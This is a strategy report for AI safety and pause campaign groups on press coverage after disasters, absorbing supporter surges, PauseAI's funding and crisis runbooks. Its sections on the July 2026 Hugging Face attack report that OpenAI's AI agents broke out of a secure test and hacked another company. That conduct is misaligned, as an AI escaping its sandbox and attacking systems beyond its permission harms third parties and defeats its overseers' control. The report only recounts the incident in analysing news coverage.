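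On average, the other papers covered 7.7 percent of the events. In the Santa Barbara paper, oil companies were the subjects of 30 events and environmentalists of 29. In the other papers, the companies appeared 56 times and the environmentalists 10 times. When Molotch and Lester added federal officials to the companies' side and local officials to the environmentalists', the split in the other papers was 91 percent to 9.

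Environmentalists had gathered 200,000 signatures, picketed, and staged a sit-in and a protest with boats. The sampled papers outside California reported none of the environmentalists' activities in the sample. Of the four scientific studies in the sample, those papers mentioned only the one that the Interior Department had paid for. The other three had local or independent funding.

Molotch and Lester did not accept that officials simply do more important things. President Nixon inspected a beach and wrongly declared it clean, while local officials were trying to tell other coastal towns that the leak had never fully stopped. Molotch and Lester mainly blamed newspapers' routines. Papers kept their staff in Washington and New York, where they could easily report on officials and executives. But national environmental groups also had offices there and sent press releases with names and phone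 numbers, so location cannot be the whole explanation.

Molotch and Lester argue elsewhere that most news comes from people who promote their own activities because coverage is useful to them. An accident is different, because the company did not want anyone to hear about it. It gives outsiders some access until officials and companies have prepared their side. The Santa Barbara figures support this only weakly:

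| Period ending | Environmentalists and local officials, Santa Barbara paper | Environmentalists and local officials, 19 other papers |
|---|---|---|
| **February 21, 1969** | 1 of 8 (13%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |
| **June 30, 1969** | 12 of 29 (41%) | 3 of 43 (7%) |
| **December 31, 1969** | 18 of 36 (50%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| **December 31, 1970** | 15 of 30 (50%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The critics' share of outside coverage rose. Molotch and Lester concluded that access had narrowed because one early event got three mentions, as many as the next 12 events combined, but a single event is not enough to show that. The decline in everyone's coverage is a better reason for critics to speak early. The *New York Times* reported half of the sampled events from the first weeks and none of those from 1970.

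### When only officials have the facts

Officials and companies also dominate early coverage because they are often the only people who know what happened. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the power company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) contradicted each other for days. A wire service reported that an NRC expert in Washington had admitted that trying to shrink a gas bubble in the reactor might cause a meltdown. The report nearly set off a panic in Harrisburg, the state capital. The White House then made one NRC official, Harold Denton, the only source of news about the reactor's condition.

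David Rubin, who led the presidential commission's study of how the public got its information, later compared this coverage with that of Chernobyl. The Soviet government said nothing for more than two days after the explosion, then very little. Western reporters turned to American officials and to experts who could not see the reactor either. One wire service relied on an unnamed person in Kiev to report 2,000 deaths, although about 30 people died in the first months. When officials release few facts, reporters do not necessarily turn to well-informed critics.

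Friedman (2011), in *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, found that the internet made far more information available after Fukushima than after the two earlier accidents and gave newspapers room for longer articles. Lazic (2013), in *News Analysis of the Fukushima Accident*, studied three American newspapers and found that they framed the accident mostly in terms of conflict, responsibility and economic consequences.

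But the experts they cited were sometimes hard to identify. Common Dreams (2011) complained that reassuring claims in the coverage often came from people with no stated expertise in the relevant science. Five days after the earthquake, one article cited only "experts" when it reported that Japan's precautions would keep Fukushima from becoming another Chernobyl. That prediction held up fairly well, since Fukushima released much less radiation than Chernobyl, but readers could not tell who had made it.

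The 2010 oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico lasted nearly three months, so critics had plenty of time to be heard. Pew Research Center's *Oil Spill* examined about 2,866 stories, from the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig until the day after BP announced that its chief executive would leave. According to a summary by the Canadian Journalism Foundation, most of the top newsmakers worked for the federal government or BP, and the media generally portrayed only two major figures positively, both of them Louisiana officials. One was Billy Nungesser, the president of a coastal parish (the Louisiana equivalent of a county). Pew Research Center quotes a *New York Times* report that he became a "go-to guy" within hours of the explosion. He was the lead newsmaker in only about 1 percent of the stories, so a critic can become nationally known with very little of the coverage, though it helped that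 Nungesser held an elected office.

People who depended on the Gulf for a living got much less attention. In 763 newspaper articles about restoring oyster reefs from before, during and after the spill, half of the coverage relied on resource managers. Local papers quoted the people who used the reefs less than 5 percent of the time.

Critics can do well over a longer period. The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* describes a study of major reporting on nuclear safety from 1970 to 1983. Newsmagazines cited more than twice as many expert critics of nuclear power as expert supporters. Anti-nuclear scientists were also much more willing than others to speak in public, which suggests that being willing to take a reporter's call is an advantage in itself. These findings are compatible with the Santa Barbara count because the nuclear study compared experts with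 one another and covered 14 years of debate, not just the weeks after an accident.

### Which groups get covered

The best evidence on which groups get covered comes from North Carolina. In *Making the News*, Andrews and Caren (2010) used a 2002–2003 survey of 187 local environmental organizations, then searched 11 daily newspapers for every article that mentioned them in the next two calendar years. They found 2,095 articles, but 41 percent of the groups did not appear in any.

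The researchers' figures imply that a group with twice the staff of an otherwise similar group got about 60 percent more coverage. Groups with more than 3,200 members got about 13 times as much as those with fewer than 30. Groups with no individual members got about five times as much as the smallest membership groups, probably because they had professional expertise. Groups that had organized or joined demonstrations got roughly 2.7 times as much as those that hadn't.

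More confrontational groups tended to get less coverage. The researchers scored each group's confrontation on a five-point scale that combined lawsuits, boycotts, disruptive action and a lack of interest in seeming moderate. Each extra point was associated with almost 40 percent less coverage. Groups that focused on changing people's lifestyles also got less coverage.

Groups that did more press work, such as sending out releases and contacting reporters, got more coverage, but most of this advantage disappeared after Andrews and Caren controlled for staff, tactics and the issues a group worked on. Having people who know the subject and have time to talk may matter more than having a press list. Publicity is less likely to have produced the larger staffs, because the groups answered the survey before the articles appeared, and controlling for the coverage they remembered from the year before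 did not change the main results. Andrews and Caren measured only how much attention a group got, not whether it was favorable, and they warn that a major disaster could change what makes a group newsworthy.

The sociologist Christopher Bail studied news coverage after such a shock. He used plagiarism detection software to compare 1,084 press releases about Muslims from 120 organizations with more than 50,000 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008, according to the UNC College of Arts and Sciences. If part of a news report closely matched a press release, the organization had probably influenced the report. *The Fringe Effect* (Bail 2012) included obscure groups because studying only famous ones would not show whether they succeeded by using mainstream messages or whether their messages became mainstream because they succeeded.

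Most of the organizations described Muslims as peaceful members of American society, but the ones with negative messages, which appealed to fear and anger, had a disproportionate influence on the news. Muslim groups' condemnations of terrorism received little attention. UNC's *Study shows increase in negative messages about Muslims in the media* (2012) reports Bail's view that the coverage also helped fringe organizations raise money and make contacts in elite conservative circles, so they did not stay on the fringe.

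The North Carolina results suggest that well-staffed, fairly conventional groups get more coverage, while Bail's suggest that frightening messages do. Part of the difference is the setting. Local newspapers in ordinary years want somebody who understands a sewage permit, while national television after a terrorist attack has more use for alarm. The North Carolina study also looked at confrontation in groups' tactics, whereas Bail looked at what groups wrote. An organization with a press officer and a respectable office can still put out terrifying messages, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

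An AI incident would probably be closer to Bail's setting, so reporters may give extra space to whoever sounds most afraid. That is a poor reason to copy the groups he studied, because an AI safety group needs engineers and legislative staff to keep believing it after the first week. Some of Bail's groups spread the claim that Muslims were secretly plotting to overthrow the government, and they could do without the trust of people who knew it was false.

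### The Union of Concerned Scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists stayed in the news from Three Mile Island to Fukushima, though it was not especially large or extreme. Faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 1969. In 1972 and 1973, two of its members, the physicist Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford, took part in long federal hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. In 1976 Robert Pollard, who had worked on reactor safety at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, resigned in protest on national television and joined the group.

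The accident at Three Mile Island three years later was a failure to keep a reactor cool, which UCS had been studying for most of the decade. Pollard also knew how the regulator worked. Reporters needed someone who could question Denton's account in technical terms, and few other critics could.

UCS also benefited from more confrontational groups. The sociologist William Gamson observed that when police arrested protesters at the site of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, reporters called UCS for an explanation. Protests by pause groups could similarly lead reporters to call policy institutes, and the two would benefit from discussing this before an incident. A policy institute that gets the interview can at least tell the reporter what the protesters want.

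UCS took the same approach in 2011 with different experts. David Lochbaum had spent 17 years in the nuclear industry and had taught at the NRC, and Edwin Lyman was a physicist. After the Fukushima accident, UCS held frequent telephone briefings where many reporters could ask questions at once. Both men also spoke to Senate committees that March. On March 17, six days after the earthquake, UCS published a report on 14 "near misses" at American reactors in 2010, so most of the work must have been under way before the accident.

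UCS presents itself as a safety watchdog and does not oppose nuclear power outright, which makes it easier for reporters to quote as an expert. A pause group could not take the same position without giving up its main demand. The attention also did not bring UCS everything it wanted. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to add emergency equipment, a smaller change than Germany's closures. UCS is also the kind of successful organization that Bail warns against generalizing from. Other groups may have hired former insiders and studied one subject for years without becoming well known.

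### Who was quoted in July 2026

Four reports on the attack at Hugging Face give a rough idea of whom reporters turned to when OpenAI admitted responsibility. They are Kahn and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*; Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*; Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, for DW; and the longer Fortune article of July 22 on whether the attack would lead to regulation. The table counts each company once per report and each outside expert or politician once, if the report included their comments on the attack.

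| Source | Kahn and Forlini | Axios | Fatimah | Fortune, July 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Hugging Face** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Academics** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Officials and legislators** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **AI safety groups** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Pause groups** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Security firms and other experts** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
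| **Total** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 19 |

The two companies supplied eight of the 19 sources, or 42 percent. In the three shorter reports, they supplied six of seven. The seventh was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He told Kahn and Forlini that AI models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable", a claim that goes well beyond what one attack could show.

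Hugging Face, the victim, offered little criticism of OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration, and two of the reports used it. Axios put it under the heading "The other side", although Delangue was praising OpenAI. A reporter on a deadline could therefore quote both companies without calling anyone, and neither would criticize the other.

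The AI safety groups, ControlAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, appeared only in the longer article, about a day after the first report. Some people would count ControlAI as a pause group because of the ban it wants. ControlAI's Connor Leahy told Fortune how people he had spoken to in Washington were reacting, which the companies had not done. The first reports mostly covered what had happened, which OpenAI knew best. The later article covered what the incident meant and what should follow, and outsiders had more to contribute on those questions.

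This is a small convenience sample. All four reports are in English and appeared within about a day of OpenAI's admission, and the same two reporters wrote two of them. Fatimah's article credits three wire services, so some of its reporting probably ran elsewhere. The sample includes no television or radio, and the count gives a single sentence the same weight as several paragraphs. Most of the variety comes from one article, and a different choice of reports could easily have produced different percentages.

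The absence of pause groups also doesn't prove that reporters ignored them. *Dilemmas, Choices, and Consequences* discusses the execution of Paul Hill, who had murdered an abortion doctor. The National Right to Life Committee, which journalists respected, was missing from the coverage, most likely because it had nothing to gain from reminding people that Hill belonged to the same movement. PauseAI had no obvious reason like this to keep quiet in July, but the four articles don't reveal whether any reporter called it.

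Coverage may become more open to outsiders with time, though one article is not enough to show a trend. Seven weeks after the admission, CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) attributed the claim in its headline to outside experts. Its reporter held a fellowship funded by a nonprofit that supports journalism about AI, so someone was assigned to the subject.

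### What to prepare

Fortune published its first report at 3:45 on a Tuesday afternoon in New York, which was 8:45 in the evening in London and before six the next morning in Sydney. A group that wants to be in the first day's coverage needs a named spokesperson who is awake at such times and a second person who can take over. It should also assign spokespeople by subject, because someone who can explain how an agent escapes a test may know little about export controls. The press page should list their names, subjects, languages and direct phone numbers. If no spokesperson knows the answer to a question, it is better to send the reporter to someone who does than to improvise.

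Within two or three hours, a group could send reporters one page of facts with a source for each. For the July attack, the page might have explained what a sandbox is (a test environment cut off from other systems) and listed earlier escapes. The page should separate what the company has said from what others have confirmed. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the attack, but Kahn and Forlini reported that OpenAI had detected the attack and made contact to disclose it. A spokesperson who repeated their account as fact would have made OpenAI look more alert than it was.

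Outsiders can sometimes establish facts themselves. In the first weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, officials put the leak at 5,000 barrels a day. SkyTruth, a tiny nonprofit that studies satellite images, and the oceanographer Ian MacDonald used public pictures of the slick to estimate a rate about five times as high. The government's final estimate was roughly twice theirs. AI groups will rarely be able to do this, because most of the evidence is on a company's computers. They can still ask for the specific records that would settle a disputed point and tell reporters which ones the company has refused to release.

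A validator is a trusted person outside a campaign who is willing to vouch publicly for its claims. For an AI escape, useful validators might include a security engineer, a former regulator and someone who has run tests at an AI company. The group should ask them beforehand which subjects they will discuss, how quickly they can respond and what ties they have to AI companies or to the group itself. It should not give them lines to repeat, because they are valuable partly because they might disagree, and a reporter will notice if three supposedly independent experts send the same sentence. People who warned early of a similar incident are natural candidates, provided that the record of their warnings includes those that turned out wrong.

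Reporters may quote a cautious answer, though spokespeople often worry that they won't. Jake Williams, a security researcher at IANS Research, told Fortune that if the attack turned out to be a failure of control in OpenAI's lab, as he strongly suspected, no business should trust the company with sensitive data again. Fortune printed the condition along with the criticism. Spokespeople can practice stating what they know, what they suspect and what finding would change their minds. They should also practice saying "I don't know" on camera without filling the silence that follows.

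Whether reporters call a group depends largely on whether they already know it. In an interview with Ruvinsky, Andrews advised small organizations to find out where reporters already are, such as at council meetings, and make their work relevant there. For AI, that could mean congressional hearings, court cases and model releases. A group that accurately explains a dull safety report is more likely to get a call a few months later. It can keep a simple log of who called, how long the reply took and whether the published quotation was accurate. This would help it judge whether the effort is worth the staff time.

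Few AI safety groups can cover several subjects in three time zones on their own. They could share a press office, like Britain's Science Media Centre, which has collected comments from scientists and sent them to newsrooms since 2002. Critics object that some of the center's money comes from companies with an interest in the science. A shared office for AI would face the same objection if AI companies paid for it, and a similar one if only campaign groups funded it. It would therefore need to publish its donors' names and include some experts who oppose a pause.

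## Building an organization that can absorb a surge of supporters

A spokesperson on the evening news can send thousands of people to a group's website within hours. Some will donate or sign up to volunteer. If nobody replies for three weeks, most will probably have lost interest, and three weeks is too short to hire and train people to reply.

People also tend to give to organizations that are already acting on the problem. In January 2017 President Trump barred travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries, and the American Civil Liberties Union had lawyers in court the next day. It raised about $24 million online that weekend, around six times what it normally raised online in a year. It could use the money because it already had offices in every state, whereas AI campaigners have no comparable network.

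### Turning recruits into members

In 1964 civil rights groups recruited students, most of them white northerners, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters. The sociologist Doug McAdam (1986) compared 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew after being accepted. The two groups believed in the cause about equally strongly, but those who went belonged to more organizations, had more activist experience and knew more of the other participants. McAdam could check this last point because the application form asked for the names of people to keep informed. But all the applicants had volunteered for something dangerous, so the results may not apply to someone who fills in a web form after seeing the news.

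Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares active and inactive local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. Han distinguishes mobilizing, which gets many people to do something quick, from organizing, which trains people and gives them responsibility. The most active chapters did both. Because the book only compares a few chapters, it can't prove that the training made them active. However, Han's later field experiments found that people did more for groups that had built some relationship with them.

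The habits that keep a group alive when few people are joining can make it bad at taking in many new members. Verta Taylor (1989) studied the National Woman's Party, a small group of mostly older, well-off white women who kept lobbying Congress for an equal rights amendment from 1945 to the mid-1960s. When a mass women's movement revived, it took over the party's contacts and its main demand. But the party had survived partly by being exclusive. Its members were close friends with a lifelong commitment, and many of the new activists joined newer organizations instead.

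### What PauseAI has built

PauseAI began in 2023 as a chat server run by its founder, Joep Meindertsma. In September 2025, after a grant from the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI reported more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who had led the French branch, then took over as chief executive, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. The fullest account of the group's structure is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal da Rui and Fournes wrote in about June 2026. They had an interest in making the group look good, but they were frank about several weaknesses.

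By then PauseAI had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people applied to volunteer each month. Under a federation charter, each national group adopts the same mission, values, public positions and code of conduct, but otherwise runs its own campaigns. The global team licenses the PauseAI name to the groups and can take it back. Local groups pass regional press calls to their national team, and the most important ones go to the global communications director. Passing calls up makes sense when hundreds of new members might start speaking for the group, though it could delay a reply to a reporter on deadline.

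In a comment on the appeal, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who came to a London march in February out of concern about present-day harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. Someone who was there replied that nobody seemed to have changed their mind, and that the organizers had agreed on the demand beforehand. PauseAI may therefore be less persuasive to newcomers than it believes.

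PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalized message to a politician in under a minute. In a campaign before an AI summit in India, 12 chapters used it to generate thousands of emails in 14 countries. This was the first time PauseAI could measure how many people took part. A tool like this can handle a surge with few extra resources and gives newcomers something to do as soon as they join. In Han's terms, this is mobilizing, which doesn't teach anyone to run a local group.

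To prepare for a surge of supporters, PauseAI holds training conferences. About 80 people from 15 countries came to the one in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian branch. An Australian volunteer's experience suggests how training can help newcomers. The volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, and the first meeting went badly. The Australian branch now shares sample emails, and an experienced member can join a newcomer's first meeting.

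PauseAI had also built a first version of a rapid-response system. By mid-2026 it had used the system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, to send volunteers a message explaining the news. Many volunteers said the message helped them explain the news to others. Da Rui and Fournes don't say how many press calls or meetings followed. This showed that PauseAI could reach its existing volunteers quickly, which is much easier than taking in new supporters.

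Some months before the Hugging Face attack, the British branch described what it hoped to do after a warning shot. Volunteers would contact every major newspaper so that articles about the incident mentioned a global pause agreement. Others would protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations. The branch assumed it would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency, although Britain's 650 constituencies would require 13,000 at that rate. At the time, it had about 20 people who did more than three hours of work a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably turned up when asked. Its director guessed that it had a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers in time with its existing staff, and about a 50 percent chance with a staff of ten.

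### Illustration: 1,000 applications in a week

Except for the 200 applications a month (roughly 50 a week), the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an incident multiplies the weekly number by 20, so that 1,000 people apply in one week. The group would need 50 introductory calls of 20 people each to include everyone.

Suppose the group has ten trained hosts who can each run two calls a week, 30 organizers who can each spend three hours a week on 15-minute follow-up conversations, and 40 local groups that can each take five newcomers a week.

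| Step | What 1,000 applicants need | Weekly capacity | Runs out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Introductory call** | 50 calls | 20 calls (400 people) | 8 times the normal rate |
| **Follow-up conversation** | 250 hours | 90 hours (360 people) | 7.2 times |
| **Place in a local group** | 1,000 places | 200 places | 4 times |

Places in local groups run out first. Training more hosts would not help, because the additional people who finished the call would have no group to join. At the end of the week, 800 people would be waiting. If applications immediately fell back to 50 a week, the groups could take in 150 people from the backlog each week, and the last person would wait more than five weeks.

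Larger calls would solve the second-easiest problem, since ten calls of 100 people would cover everyone. Creating more local places is harder. PauseAI's German branch starts a local group by sending a full-time volunteer to the city to help with the first event. This is thorough, but the branch couldn't do it in 30 cities at once. A quicker method is to introduce newcomers from the same town to each other and give them written instructions for a first meeting. They would then at least know someone else taking part, which McAdam's results suggest is important.

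Groups have to train hosts before an incident happens. If every host trained one more each month, ten hosts would become 40 in two months. That would be far too slow in the week of an incident, though it is fast enough during a quiet period.

PauseAI's real capacity is probably lower than in this example. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation could absorb them, though some chapters had room. Later in 2026, a resignation set off a week of intense interest in AI safety. Fournes urged people who worked in the field to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians, preferably through an existing group, saying, "We are capacity constrained and need your help." Asking experienced professionals made sense because they needed less training than the general public.

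### Money, and what happened in October 2026

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, according to Fournes. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is at least 60 times PauseAI's total spending, though a research organization has to pay for expensive engineers and computing.

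The June appeal set out three budgets:

| Annual budget | What PauseAI would do with it |
|---|---|
| **$300,000** | Keep its executive team and hold two training conferences a year, without growing |
| **About $1 million** | Hire operations, policy and fundraising directors and two regional organizers; help start new chapters |
| **About $3.5 million** | Have five regional organizers, public affairs staff in key countries and a content team; run its first paid campaigns; increase support for chapters about tenfold |

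Only the larger two budgets would add much capacity for a surge. PauseAI had already advertised for a policy director in 2025, so it had either failed to fill the job or lost the person who took it. The previous Christmas, supporters had offered €21,000 in matched donations, which would cover about one month of the smallest budget.

PauseAI expected to run out of money in October. Fournes told a volunteer that a new donation should last about two months, and that PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers if necessary. The group survived October. On November 21 it held a rally of around 1,000 people, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The rally doesn't prove that the group had found lasting funding, and the donation would have run out around the end of the year.

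Going back to relying on volunteers might keep PauseAI alive, much as a small core of members kept the National Woman's Party going. But PauseAI would lose the paid organizers it would need most in a surge, and money that arrives after an incident is a poor substitute for them. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups needed more money within weeks and that turning money into results takes time. Gates had founded one of these groups and so was not a neutral source, but the point about time is hard to dispute.

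### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organizations with different leaders, but most people would not guess this from their names. PauseAI's website once listed PauseAI US among the national organizations in its network. In the months after the Hugging Face attack, PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership. It said it criticizes people's actions but does not attack their character. It believes such attacks conflict with nonviolence and alienate people the movement needs.

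Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, believes that working for an AI company is wrong and that campaigners should bluntly tell the companies' employees so. People were already arguing about this in the comments on the June appeal. One person who works on AI safety complained of repeated personal attacks by Elmore, including a comparison to a supporter of slavery. PauseAI US's development director replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise, so it is useful for someone to challenge them. Another employee said the group's main priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. But Elmore had said that her posts represented the outlook of PauseAI US, which made it hard for the group to treat them as private opinions.

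PauseAI's complaint is reasonable, but its rule is too broad. The public's trust in the head of an AI company should depend partly on that person's record of keeping promises, which is a question of character. A rule against personal abuse would have covered the same complaints. Some of Elmore's defenders argue that a harsh group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics by one part of a movement could increase support for the moderate part. But this effect depends on people seeing a contrast between the two groups, which is hard when both are called PauseAI.

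Reporters have already confused these groups with one another. In April 2026, after an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, Fortune published *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), about the groups facing questions over the attack. The headline used the name "Pause AI", and the photograph at the top showed Elmore.

The two groups might contradict each other after the next incident. In *Into the endgame*, its message after the Hugging Face attack, PauseAI told AI company employees that it had no interest in punishing them. But Elmore has raised the prospect of Nuremberg-style trials for AI developers. A reporter unaware of the break between the groups could quote either position as PauseAI's, and an AI company could use the quarrel to avoid talking about the incident.

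The federation charter can't settle this dispute, because PauseAI US is independent and kept the name. The break also left PauseAI without an endorsed leadership in the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, so it is unclear where PauseAI would send American volunteers after an incident. Before the break, *Where I am donating in 2024* had already placed PauseAI US among its top five choices and PauseAI a tier lower.

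A public split does less damage before an incident than during one. As one commenter on the June appeal said, only a change of name would really solve the problem. If neither group changes its name, each could put one sentence about the separation at the top of its press page, with the other group's phone number, even if they agree on nothing else.

### Organizers, researchers or lobbyists

PauseAI wants donors to move their money from research on making AI behave safely to policy work, treaty proposals and campaigning. The July attack is a poor argument for moving all of that money, because without the researchers at Redwood and METR who investigated the attack, campaigners would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

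Direct lobbying is a more obvious rival because it aims at the same result. A commenter on the June appeal observed that the Trump administration had restricted Anthropic's most advanced models without a visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but said a decision one president makes overnight can disappear just as quickly. Da Rui and Fournes also admit that countries reached earlier moratoriums, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong public movement. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have far more to gain from continuing.

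Their best evidence is a meeting with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. This is one politician's explanation, but it fits what happened in Britain, where ControlAI's briefings won over dozens of legislators but didn't change government policy. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, similarly argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as a top priority.

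Election spending is another way to pressure politicians. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political action committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money in the United States by October 2026. These committees can act faster than a network of local groups, but their influence depends on donors and elections. Lobbying groups are not necessarily a safer investment either. The Center for AI Policy was in the same donor's top five in 2024 and closed the following year.

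Groups can also borrow capacity from established organizations, which already have members, staff and local branches. This is much quicker than building it from nothing. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on October 20, 2026, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. One partner, Humans in Control, had existed only since January. The protest went ahead, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported on a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. However, most of these partners have other causes to return to and are on the political left, which could put off conservatives.

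A cheaper option is to let supporters recruit each other. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a membership group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a short statement that AI is an emergency and then spread the word. The group could grow quickly because it would ask little of new members. Han's work suggests that, for the same reason, many of them would do little else unless somebody also trained them.

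PauseAI's second budget is $700,000 a year more than its first, a small sum for a large donor and about 2 percent of Redwood's grant. The extra money would pay for regional organizers, who would be useful even without an incident and could not be ready in time if hired after one. This is a good case for the second budget, but the case for $3.5 million is much weaker. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years with ten times its resources, but it has never managed close to that much money. The appeal gives the number of people who apply each month but not the number still active three months later. A donor should ask how many stay active before paying to attract more applicants.

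## What to do in the first hours, weeks and months

A group with money, trained hosts and a draft bill can still waste the first day of an incident because nobody knows who approves the statement. It can settle such questions beforehand in a runbook, which is a written list of who does what and in which order. Gun control campaigners in Australia had something like this in 1996, when the country's governments agreed on sweeping reforms 12 days after a mass shooting.

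### Australia after Port Arthur

On Sunday, April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. The news broke at about 3 p.m. At 4:39 p.m., Simon Chapman, a public health academic, sent the media a statement from the Coalition for Gun Control calling on Prime Minister John Howard to act the next day. In *Over Our Dead Bodies* (1998), Chapman argues that campaigners need disaster plans just as hospitals do.

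The coalition had written its plan after a shooting north of Sydney in 1992. *Port Arthur and the battle for tougher gun laws* (University of Sydney, 2021) gives the recollections of Rebecca Peters, the coalition's main spokesperson. The coalition had lined up 350 organizations, including churches, medical associations and police unions. It had compared every state's gun laws, proposed national standards and kept its list of demands short enough for reporters to repeat. It had also collected the findings of earlier inquiries, most of which governments had ignored, and Peters believes this headed off another inquiry.

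Chapman says there were more than 300 supporting organizations. His book is probably more reliable on details because he drafted it within months of the events. The 2021 article says this was before mobile phones, but Chapman describes Peters answering two.

Nearly all the campaigners were volunteers, and they improvised their office. Peters sent faxes from her kitchen, on the same phone line she had told journalists to call, until the university lent the coalition a room.

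They also improvised their best piece of lobbying. On Friday, May 3, the day before a rally in Sydney, they asked the leaders of New South Wales to sign four demands. They went first to the state opposition leader, who belonged to Howard's party and would not want to seem to oppose him. The opposition leader signed on behalf of his whole side of parliament. The Labor premier, Bob Carr, had refused to introduce gun registration without cross-party support. He kept the campaigners waiting for more than an hour, then signed too.

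One demand, for "registration of the ownership of all guns", was badly worded. In June one signatory claimed he had agreed only to a list of gun owners, not of their guns. Chapman thinks "registration of every gun" would have been clearer.

Much depended on Howard, who had been in office for less than two months and was far from the next election. His side governed seven of the eight states and territories, and the federal opposition supported him. On May 10 the country's police ministers agreed to register all guns, require a genuine reason for owning one, and ban most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Federal officials had drafted the terms from a 1990 government report, not from the coalition's papers. When some states wavered in July, Howard threatened a national referendum.

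Gun control groups had campaigned after several earlier massacres and won only piecemeal changes. Chapman himself writes that ordinary citizens and politicians greatly overshadowed the organized groups in 1996. The coalition's preparation probably made delay harder, but there would probably have been no national agreement without Howard. Both accounts rely on coalition members, and neither can show what Howard would have done without the coalition.

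### Runbooks proposed for AI

In early 2026, someone who works on AI policy wrote a memo urging AI organizations to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics, as COVID-19 did. The memo recommends writing a checklist of specific tasks for each of the one to three most likely crises and updating it twice a year. It also recommends that staff work backwards from the checklist to identify what they would wish they had already done.

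The author posted the memo after the Hugging Face attack and said that some people had found planning processes inspired by the memo very helpful in their response. This is encouraging but secondhand, and the author did not name the groups or say what they had done differently.

Other AI safety researchers have proposed separate lists for the first 72 hours, week and month, stating who drafts the explanation, who briefs policymakers and which foreign counterparts to contact. The London policy institute Chatham House suggests that international bodies agree on red lines beforehand, so that crossing one sets off a known procedure.

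Nobody seems to have independently tested whether any of this changes policy. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm calls the idea a hypothesis and reports finding very little work, even in other fields, on how outside advocates should position themselves for a crisis.

A group also has to decide when an event is big enough to start the runbook. According to the memo, a group that gets this wrong damages every other group's credibility, but most groups will probably start too late. One commenter would reserve the runbook for events on the scale of the 1929 crash or Pearl Harbor, and doubted that even COVID-19 was big enough. By that standard, no group would have started its runbook in July 2026. Two levels would work better: a limited response of statements, press calls and briefings, and a full response in which all other work stops.

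### The decisions in order

This runbook is for a small campaign group. One person can hold several roles, but each decision needs one named person responsible for it and a named deputy.

| When | Decision | Who decides | What must already exist | What would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First 2 hours** | Start the runbook, and at which level? | Duty officer | Phone list, planned incidents, criteria for each level | No evidence that AI was involved |
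| **First 72 hours** | What can we say? | Communications lead, after a second person checks the facts | Explanation with blanks, list of earlier cases | The only source is anonymous or has been wrong before |
| **First 72 hours** | Which validators do we call? | Communications lead | List of experts, their subjects and their ties | They have not seen the evidence |
| **First week** | Which one demand do we make? | Director | Two or three demands, each with a text | The known facts do not support it |
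| **First week** | Whom do we brief? | Policy lead | Names of legislative staff, a one-page summary | We have nothing specific to ask for |
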